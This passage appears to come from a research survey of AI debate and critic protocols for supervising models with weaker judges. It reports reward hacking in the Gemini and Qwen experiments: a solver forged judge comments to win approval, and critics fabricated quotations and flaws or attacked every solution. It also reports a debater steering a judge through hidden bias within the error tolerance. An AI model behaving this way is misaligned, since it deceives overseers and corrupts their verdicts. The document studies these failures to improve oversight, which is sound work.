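Khan and colleagues compared two protocols. In *debate*, two copies of a model defended opposite answers for three rounds, and the judge then chose between them. In *consultancy*, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. In both protocols the models could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

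| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive without telling them which answers were true. In the main method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model that couldn't see the story picked the most convincing. Language-model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but they became less accurate as consultants did, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at arguing for the truth and poor at arguing for falsehoods, so selection had more room to improve the false arguments.

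The verified quotations did a lot to connect persuasion with truth. Judges who saw arguments without quotations were less accurate in both protocols. Judges who saw only quotations were more accurate than those who saw both, so the arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. They point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct.

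But quotations can't be the whole explanation, because consultants had them too. Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect missing information helps to explain the difference between debate and consultancy. A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell which passages a consultant has left out, but in a debate the opponent has an incentive to quote them. The human judges' mistakes fit this account. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong by failing to get the consultant to produce the passage that would have exposed the wrong answer. In debate, the usual cause was a weak argument from the side that was right, often because of poorly chosen quotations.

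In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to win debates, using the confidence of a language-model judge as the reward. They also trained a separate consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent. Neither reward depended on which answer was correct.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training increased how often the consultant persuaded the judge, from 36% of the time to about half, but did not improve accuracy.

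The two models learned different ways to win. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before this training. The trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, although this change was barely distinguishable from chance. Nearly everything the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first.

Arnesen and colleagues also scored the models at each stage with a second judge that was not used in training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's scores for the debaters, but only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge used to train them.

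Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% when it read speeches side by side from two consultants who didn't respond to each other, and 77% with debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the best evidence for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues add that training against an opponent may discourage empty tactics such as repetition, which look weaker next to a well-supported case. They argue that rewarding a tactic shouldn't make judges more accurate if it works equally well for true and false claims.

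In both experiments, the judge needed information from the story but could understand a relevant passage as soon as it appeared. An evaluator who can't follow a proof lacks this help. Quoting the proof exactly doesn't settle a dispute about it, and an opponent can only add a second claim that the evaluator can't check. Each debate also had one correct side by design, whereas a critic may be attacking an answer with no flaws.

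The models were also much weaker than today's. Stronger debaters might find better ways to mislead the judge, which could change its accuracy, and Arnesen and colleagues did not rule this out.

### Steering a judge with accurate statements

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many accurate ways to win an argument, so even when a debate leads to the right verdict, a debater can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater can prove this with evidence that also points subtly to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge then reaches the correct verdict on safety but also forms a view about blame, which the debate was not meant to examine.

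Holland and colleagues analysed this mathematically in an existing debate protocol for computations too long for the judge to repeat. One debater goes through the computation and reports the probability of each next step. The other can stop the debate to dispute a report, and the judge then checks only that report. Because estimates are never exact, the judge allows an error of up to 1/(4d), where d is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors.

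A debater can use this tolerance to signal a hidden fact by shifting every report slightly up or slightly down, depending on the fact. If the shift Δ is smaller than 1/(16d), no single report is wrong enough for the opponent to challenge successfully, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed a substantial part of the fact.

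The effect can build up very slowly. In the protocol's most favourable case d is 150, so the shift Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, and Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. This matters for the huge computations the protocol is meant to cover, but not for an ordinary exchange of arguments. The theorem measures how much a transcript reveals, not whether a judge would notice the signal or change their mind because of it. The bridge example needs far fewer statements, because a person can take a hint from a single well-chosen fact, but Holland and colleagues did not test that example on people.

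As a partial remedy, they propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent lean across many reports as well as an error in a single report. Averaging over 100 reports can reveal a lean about a tenth as large as could be detected before. Under their assumptions, a debater with a true claim and no lean still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy requires more checking by the judge, and it works only because the judge can estimate the correct value of each report, so an evaluator who can't check individual claims can't use it to measure a lean.

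## Training experiments with judges too weak to check the critic

In 2026 two teams trained language models to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge, whose verdicts determined the rewards for both solver and critic. In both experiments, training made the critic less likely to acknowledge that a solution was correct, yet the solutions themselves became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the larger experiment, with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The other team used Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. All the problems had known answers, which the researchers used to measure how often the solver and the judge were right, but not to set the rewards.

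### The Gemini experiment

One model played both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a competition problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. As the critic, it read that solution and wrote a short critique. In both roles, it could reason privately before writing the part that others saw. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether the solver's final answer was correct.

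The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the solver and critic each received a reward equal to their share of the votes. Six votes for the solver, for example, gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This rule applied whether or not the solution was right, so a critic that confirmed a correct solution and convinced the judge of it received no reward.

The researchers did not update the judge during training. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The judge was therefore too weak to be relied on, but it could often work out the answer without help from either player.

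To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. Suppose 750 of 1,000 answers are correct. A judge that approves all 1,000 is right 75% of the time, but its verdicts don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and its MCC is 0 by convention. A judge that approves 700 of the correct answers and 100 of the wrong ones is right 85% of the time and has an MCC of about 0.58. The MCC falls if the solver learns to win approval for wrong answers or the critic learns to get correct ones rejected.

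### Training with and without a critic

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It had learned to add remarks to its solutions that read as if the judge or an opponent had written them. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

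In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 before lunch. The problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The solver reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might be left and that letter 9 would always come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the others are done, so the correct count is 704. After its calculation, the solver added invented comments in which the critic and the judge agreed that the logic was sound, and the real judge approved the answer.

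Adding a critic kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy.

| How the solver trained | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| With a critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alone, rewarded for matching the known answer | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true labels. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy with the critic levelled off after its peak instead of falling. A developer without true labels can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy from falling afterwards is more useful than the table suggests.

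The evidence for the higher peak is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the better peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They compared three runs without a critic, which differed only in their random seeds, with four debate runs that differed in word limit or prompt. They trained on true labels in a single run. Debate also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly may take longer to discover tricks as well as mathematics, which could explain part of the judge's stability.

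Another result helps to explain why tricks spread from one problem to another. The researchers compared the model's rewards on training problems with its rewards on problems it hadn't seen. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from the known answers, and this difference was larger when they trained on only a fifth of the data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a solver that has learned to impersonate the judge can do so on any problem, while learning to count orderings of letters doesn't help it with geometry.

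### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They later capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. All three limits worked about equally well, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

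Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. A short objection is often enough for the problems in these experiments, but a gap in a long specialist proof might need several pages of background before a reader could understand the complaint. A length limit that curbs empty rhetoric could therefore also exclude the most important objections.

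Leaving the critic untrained would be another way to keep it from learning to exploit the judge. But in preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training the solver alone. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The best-of-n experiments by Arcadia Alignment are evidence against this, since choosing the most damaging critique added almost nothing to the benefit of an ordinary one. The two findings may be compatible, because only a solver in training can learn over many questions what a fixed critic tends to miss.

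### The same critic before two judges

Against the standard judge, the critic came to rely on two kinds of argument. It pointed to steps that the solver really had skipped or failed to justify, and these arguments convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

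Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The default prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. Other runs used a prompt to find the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Both prompts led to the same behaviour because both used the same reward, 1 − r, which penalised the critic for honestly confirming correct solutions.

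In two of the published debates, the standard judge was able to check the critic's claim. In one, the solver needed the smallest possible sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1, subject to a further condition. It calculated that the sum was at least 3.62 and assumed that it could equal 3.62. The critic objected that no three numbers meeting the conditions have that sum. The judge could confirm this, because the bound can be reached only if all three numbers are equal, which makes each of them 1 and their sum 3. In the other debate, the solution was correct, but the critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself in a special case where one term is zero. The judge checked the algebra, found no contradiction and sided with the solver.

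Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and the critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Nearly all of its valid objections concerned copying errors.

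This comparison is the most direct evidence from the two experiments for the argument that critics invent flaws when nobody can check them. The model, the problems and the reward scheme stayed the same, but the critic moved from real gaps and quibbles to fabrication when the judge became less able to check. The evidence is qualitative, however, and comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts that doesn't give the share of fabricated objections or how often the judge accepted them.

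The invented quotations also show how much a claim's checkability depends on the evaluator. The judge had the solution, and a person could have searched it for the quoted words in seconds. A program like the one that verified quotations in the short-story debates of 2024 would have caught every invented quotation, but not a false claim that the solver had misread the problem.

In a further test, the researchers instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers, and in some runs they also told the critic to attack correct solutions and defend wrong ones. The solver's accuracy started much lower than usual, but training brought it back to roughly its usual peak. Early on, the solver sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it solved the problems correctly, probably because that was the easier way to win. The critic had no similar incentive to become honest. It kept inventing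 arithmetic errors when debating before the weakened judge, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in debates with ordinary prompts.

Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept a critic that lies, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They intend to discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so on their view the critic succeeds if the solver becomes more accurate. That standard doesn't carry over to a critic whose objections people read to decide whether to trust a piece of work, because those readers rely on the objections themselves. The team was also disappointed that the critic mixed specific mistakes with demands that the judge rule against a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

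### What a rebuttal adds

Giving the solver another turn to answer the critic helped when the judge was weakened. The judge's MCC held up best in debates with this rebuttal, less well in debates without it, and worst when there was no critic. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the solver trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the solver trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, which already held up without a rebuttal, adding one made no difference.

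In one debate, the solver had correctly found two numbers x and y such that y is three quarters of x and xʸ = yˣ. The critic urged the judge to look hard at one derivative and the solver's conclusions from it, but named no error. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and explained how it had used it, and the weakened judge approved the answer. Such a vague hint is hard to refute because it asserts so little, but it becomes much less persuasive once somebody has explained the step.

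The solver's rebuttals also fell short of reasoned argument. The solver copied the critic's bold type and capitals and added accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than in debates without a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but say they had hoped both players would behave better.

Other experiments with rebuttals had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, but it tested models without training them and left open whether rebuttals are useful during training. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on coding questions and puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs.

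A rebuttal probably helps most when the critic's false claim is easy to expose. If the critic invents a quotation, the solver can point out that the words appear nowhere in the solution, which the judge can easily check. If the critic alleges a deep gap in the solution, the solver's denial gives the judge nothing as simple to check.

### Knowing the verdict and convincing the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. To see whether the critic could do better, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. They tried two different rewards, one for correctly saying whether a solution was right or wrong, and one for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. The second required the critic to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

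The critic learned the first task reasonably well and the second only slowly. The two rewards are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The contrast still suggests that the model could tell whether many answers were correct but could not get the judge to agree.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too erratic to give a clear signal or too unlikely to change its first assessment, but they did not determine which. If the judge had accepted every argument it read, the task should have been easy, since the critic could have classified the solution and then argued for its own verdict. The result fits a judge that is easier to persuade to reject a solution than to reach the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues also suspect this, and think it is harder to learn to lead a judge to the right conclusion than to point out mistakes or exploit blind spots.

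The rules of the game added to the difficulty because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can end in a correct answer. Even when the judge can confirm the critic's claim that a step is unjustified, the judge may not know whether the solver's answer is wrong and may have to work out the answer alone.

### The Qwen experiment

The other team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The main judge was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the shorter form of debate, the solver gave a solution and the critic replied. In the longer form, the solver then answered the critique and the critic made a final statement. For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver without a critic, either on the judge's verdicts or on the known answers.

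With the weak judge, solutions became more accurate in every condition. The solver trained on known answers did best, the solver trained alone on the judge's verdicts did worst, and both forms of debate fell in between, as the researchers had predicted. When they used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the conditions no longer differed detectably, probably because that judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add little.

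After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, the weak judge's verdicts were correct much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete and inadequate, whatever it contained, in extremely harsh and emotional language. In the longer debate, it also learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer respond. The weak judge sided with the critic. Solutions still kept improving, which can happen when wrongful rejections slow the solver's learning without reversing it.

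The researchers blamed two features of the game. The critic always gained from a rejection and had no separate reason to be honest, and it had the last word. They proposed penalizing the critic heavily whenever the solver could show that a critique was spurious, and having both players make their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would make the protocol sound or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

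Simultaneous statements would stop the critic from saving its attack until nobody can answer. Penalizing critiques that the solver shows to be spurious is a weaker remedy, because somebody has to decide whether the solver has shown this. A solver would gain by calling every critique spurious, including the genuine ones, and a judge that couldn't check the critique may be no better at checking the reply.

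The results come from a single random seed, so another run might look different, although the researchers say their other experiments were consistent with these results. They also spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the prompts for the solver trained alone, which may have favoured debate. They didn't do a run with a fixed critic, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from training the critic.

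### Why one judge held up and the other did not

The Gemini critic also gained from every rejection and spoke last in debates without a rebuttal, the two features that the Qwen team blamed. Yet the standard Gemini judge remained fairly reliable, so the incentive to attack everything must combine with something else to make the judge fail.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
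| Length of each critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or over 500 words |
| Critic's behaviour late in training | Skipped steps and quibbles | Harsh attacks on every solution |
| Judge's verdicts | Stable for much of training | Much worse after about 50 steps |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |
| Debate runs reported | Four | One seed |

Critique length is an obvious possible cause, because the Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge when its critiques had no word limit. The judge's strength is another. Weakening the judge was enough to make the Gemini critic start bluffing even with a word limit, and the stronger of the two judges in the Qwen experiment deteriorated more slowly.

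As a further reason, Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and that the other team had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short, whereas their own solver and critic both had more to learn about the mathematics. A critic that can still get better at finding errors can raise its reward honestly, but one with few errors left to find can raise it only by persuading the judge. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to establish it.

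Criticism can help a judge reject wrong answers without making it reject more correct ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used critics that could agree or disagree and had not been trained to win debates. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, where judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two, once a critic had spoken, judges checked the solutions far less often and took its disagreement as evidence of an error. Training a critic to win debates in front of judges like these would reward it for sounding reliable.

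### What carries over to flaws nobody can check

Someone stronger than the judge could have settled every objection in these experiments. The problems have short solutions and known answers, and a good mathematician could have dealt with most of the critiques in minutes. But the critic's reward depended only on the judge's assessment, so a false claim that the judge couldn't refute earned the same reward as one that nobody could refute. The critic's false claims to the weakened Gemini judge are therefore fair evidence of what a critic would learn to do when nobody can check the flaws it alleges.

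The improvement in the solver is less likely to carry over. It requires the judge to reject wrong solutions more often than correct ones, and in these experiments the judge could do that without the critic's help. The standard Gemini judge could solve two thirds of the problems alone, and even a judge that can't solve a problem may notice that a calculation contradicts itself. An evaluator with a 900-page proof may have no comparable information, and a critic that attacks every proof doesn't provide any. Kenton and colleagues expect sound reasoning to be harder to tell from plausible argument in subjects without definite answers.

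The known answers also showed that when the Gemini solver trained alone, its accuracy fell while its reward rose. A developer without labels would have seen only the reward. Kenton and colleagues did run one check that needs no labels, matching solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. The solver got better at winning until about 40% of training and the critic until about 25%, and neither improved consistently after that. But a critic that had learned to win by bluffing could produce the same pattern as one that had learned to find real flaws.

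## Judging the critic when the objection cannot be checked

An evaluator who can't tell whether an objection is true may still be able to judge whether the critic should be believed. People do this when two doctors or two expert witnesses contradict each other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says they can either try to work out the answer themselves, which is unpromising because the experts have so much more training, or assess how reliable the experts are.

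In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who lacks the time, money or ability to learn a subject can justifiably choose between rival experts. Much of what experts say is what he calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't establish whether it is true. An objection the evaluator can't check is esoteric in this sense. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use instead: the experts' arguments and replies, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

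Each of these can help us judge an AI critic only if it differs between critics that find real flaws and critics that invent them, and still differs after training has rewarded the critic for being believed.

### Arguments and replies

A novice who can't follow an argument may still learn something from how the exchange goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages to, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He trusts quick, smooth replies much less, because practised debaters and coached witnesses can give them too.

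A language model can write a fluent reply to almost anything, so a critic's ability to answer every rebuttal is poor evidence that it knows the subject. Training a critic to get its objections accepted would reinforce the habit of always replying, because an unanswered rebuttal probably makes an objection less believable. Whether the reply addresses the rebuttal is more informative. In one transcript from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped the line that lowers a running count, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the solver pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. A reader who couldn't run the program could still have noticed that the reply ignored the line. But a critic with more training might discuss the line and misdescribe what it does.

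A display of careful work can also change a verdict without adding any evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations that were supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and the judge always saw a customer review that revealed any fault. Every model judged each recommendation several times, with different information about how the recommending system had made its choice. This ranged from no account, through a four-step summary, to a long walkthrough that claimed to have checked every requirement.

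The judges caught 99 to 100% of the faulty recommendations whichever account they saw. But when the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the judges wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the longest one. One Qwen model's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two of Anthropic's Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. If these verdicts set a policy's reward, a correct recommendation would receive 0.61 on average without an account and 0.40 with the longest one, so the policy would learn to leave out the account. The gap in reward between correct and faulty recommendations would also shrink from about 0.60 to 0.40, although the recommendations and the evidence were the same.

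In about 60% of these wrongful rejections, the judge's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that reason and lowered the number of wrongful rejections. Even then, three of the five models rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer, partly because they treated claims as false when no review confirmed them. The Qwen model was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Three of the other models were about 7 to 16 points less confident when they wrongly rejected one.

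The extra detail changed how readily the judges rejected a recommendation but had little effect on how well they could tell good ones from bad. Chen and colleagues tested accounts written on behalf of the system under review, so a critic's display of work might have a different effect. The judges could also see the decisive evidence throughout, so the study does not show what such displays do when a flaw is hidden.

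### Agreement among critics

When several critics report the same flaw, their agreement is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

He shows this with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y stand for two critics objecting to an answer. Their objections together multiply the odds of a flaw by

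[P(X | flaw) / P(X | no flaw)] × [P(Y | X, flaw) / P(Y | X, no flaw)]

The second fraction measures how much evidence the second critic's agreement adds. It equals 1, meaning the agreement adds nothing, whenever that critic is as likely to agree with a false objection as with a true one, even if it agrees only 40% of the time. So occasional disagreement between two critics doesn't prove that their agreement is strong evidence. In the earlier example, one critic's objection raised the probability of a flaw from 30% to 77%. Agreement from an independent critic with the same error rates would raise it to 96%, while agreement from one that echoed the first would leave it at 77%.

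AI critics often share training data and sometimes the same parent model. Nobody in these studies measured the overlap between critics directly, but two groups measured it between AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation φ of 0.391. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth gives

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

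All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none, the kind of mistake that would lead several critics to invent the same flaw.

The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when unanimous. Varying the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using critics from different developers may therefore help somewhat, but far less than using the same number of independent critics would.

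Training critics to get their claims accepted could make the overlap worse. Critics that learn from the same evaluator would tend to find the same persuasive complaints, so their agreement would partly reflect what that evaluator believes. Payment rules based on agreement have the same problem.

Two critics agreeing on the precise location of a flaw is better evidence that the flaw is real than two critics agreeing that an answer is bad. If they each picked a step from a 500-step proof independently and at random, they would name the same step only once in 500 tries on average. But critics don't invent flaws at random, and both could easily object to the same unusual but correct step.

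### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts accept. A critic's credentials might be its benchmark scores or the approval of a second model that reviews its reports. A critic can't earn a benchmark score just by writing persuasively, but the test can only include flaws that somebody could identify, and further training may change the critic's behaviour afterwards. Approval from a second model is easier to fake if it also affects the critic's reward, because the critic can then learn what the second model overlooks.

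An expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Evaluators can know an AI critic's incentives much more exactly than a juror can know a witness's, because developers choose the reward rule. The critic also can't disguise that rule by changing how it writes.

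If a critic earns a point for every rejected answer, its objections deserve some suspicion, and an admission that the answer is correct deserves more weight. But training on such a rule makes admissions rare. In the Qwen training experiment, the critic even learned to approve a solution at first and attack it once the solver could no longer reply. An evaluator who knows the reward rule still can't tell which objections are genuine, because the critic earns the same point for a rejection whether its objection is true or invented.

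Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because the novice then has no unbiased expert for comparison. Critics from different developers would share such a bias if they had all learned from human approval.

### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. To score past answers, a novice has to know which ones were right, and Goldman argues that this is possible because a statement can be esoteric now and easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can also see that a repair worked. If an expert keeps succeeding at questions with thousands of possible answers, luck is not a plausible explanation.

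A critic can build a track record from objections that the evaluator couldn't check at the time but that were settled later. It might warn that a program will fail under rare conditions that eventually occur, or report a gap in a proof that a specialist confirms after a month's work. Its successes on these claims are evidence about its other uncheckable claims, as long as it couldn't predict which ones somebody would settle.

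Most records will instead come from objections that the evaluator can check straight away, which are much weaker evidence about the ones they can't check. Suppose 70 of a critic's 100 objections are checkable and 66 of those are genuine. The critic is right about 94% of the checkable objections, but it could have fabricated all of the other 30. Training gives it no reason to treat the two groups alike, since a false objection loses reward if the evaluator can check it but otherwise earns as much as a true one.

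The Gemini experiment gives this worry some support, because the critic relied on real gaps and quibbles when trained with the standard judge but mostly on bluffs when trained with the weakened one. These were separate training runs, so they don't show a single critic being honest about flaws people can check while inventing ones they can't. A model might also carry over a habit of accuracy from objections people can check, though the reward for invention would work against this.

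A good record can even give a critic more to gain from inventing flaws. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had learned that a model was reliable were more likely to believe it when it later argued for a wrong answer. Evaluators would probably be more willing to accept all the uncheckable objections, including false ones, from a critic with a 94% record.

A more useful record would come from having specialists settle a random sample of the objections the evaluator can't check, drawn after the critic has made them. If 45 out of 50 proved genuine, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all such objections that are genuine would run from about 79% to 96%. The specialists would have to repeat this as training changed the critic, and the record would leave out objections that they couldn't settle either. Goldman suggests that experts with proven records can vouch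 for the people they train. That inference is weaker for AI systems, because another round of training with a different reward could make a successor behave differently.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

People who know that a model has a good record may stop looking for its mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants rated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without other AI systems, and gave a final rating.

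About half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its own answer. They were right 73% of the time and the other participants 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Despite roughly 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have. Specialists who reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of it was likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

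Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research did give them some evidence about whether it was correct. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One said they had no choice but to lean toward its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

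Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that led to correct answers averaged 4.5 human messages, compared with 5.6 for those that led to wrong answers, and people did best when they asked nothing. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, although easier questions could also explain the shorter conversations. This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning.

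Deferring is no use for training, though, because an evaluator who approves every answer rewards right and wrong ones equally.

An evaluator who trusts the policy would tend to dismiss genuine objections, while one who trusts the critic would risk accepting fabricated ones. The experiment had no critic, but its participants took the absence of contrary evidence as support for the model's answer. An evaluator will hardly ever find evidence against an objection that cannot be checked, so if they reason as the participants did, searching would make them more confident in the objection whether it is genuine or fabricated.

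### Testimony or a claim to check

An evaluator can treat an objection as testimony, to be believed if the critic seems reliable, or as a claim to investigate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined which approach AI judges take. A stronger model wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

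The researchers compared these verdicts with ones the judge gave when the solver defended its own answer and there was no critic. They scored both with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also had another model read samples of the judge's correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking.

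| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain with critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

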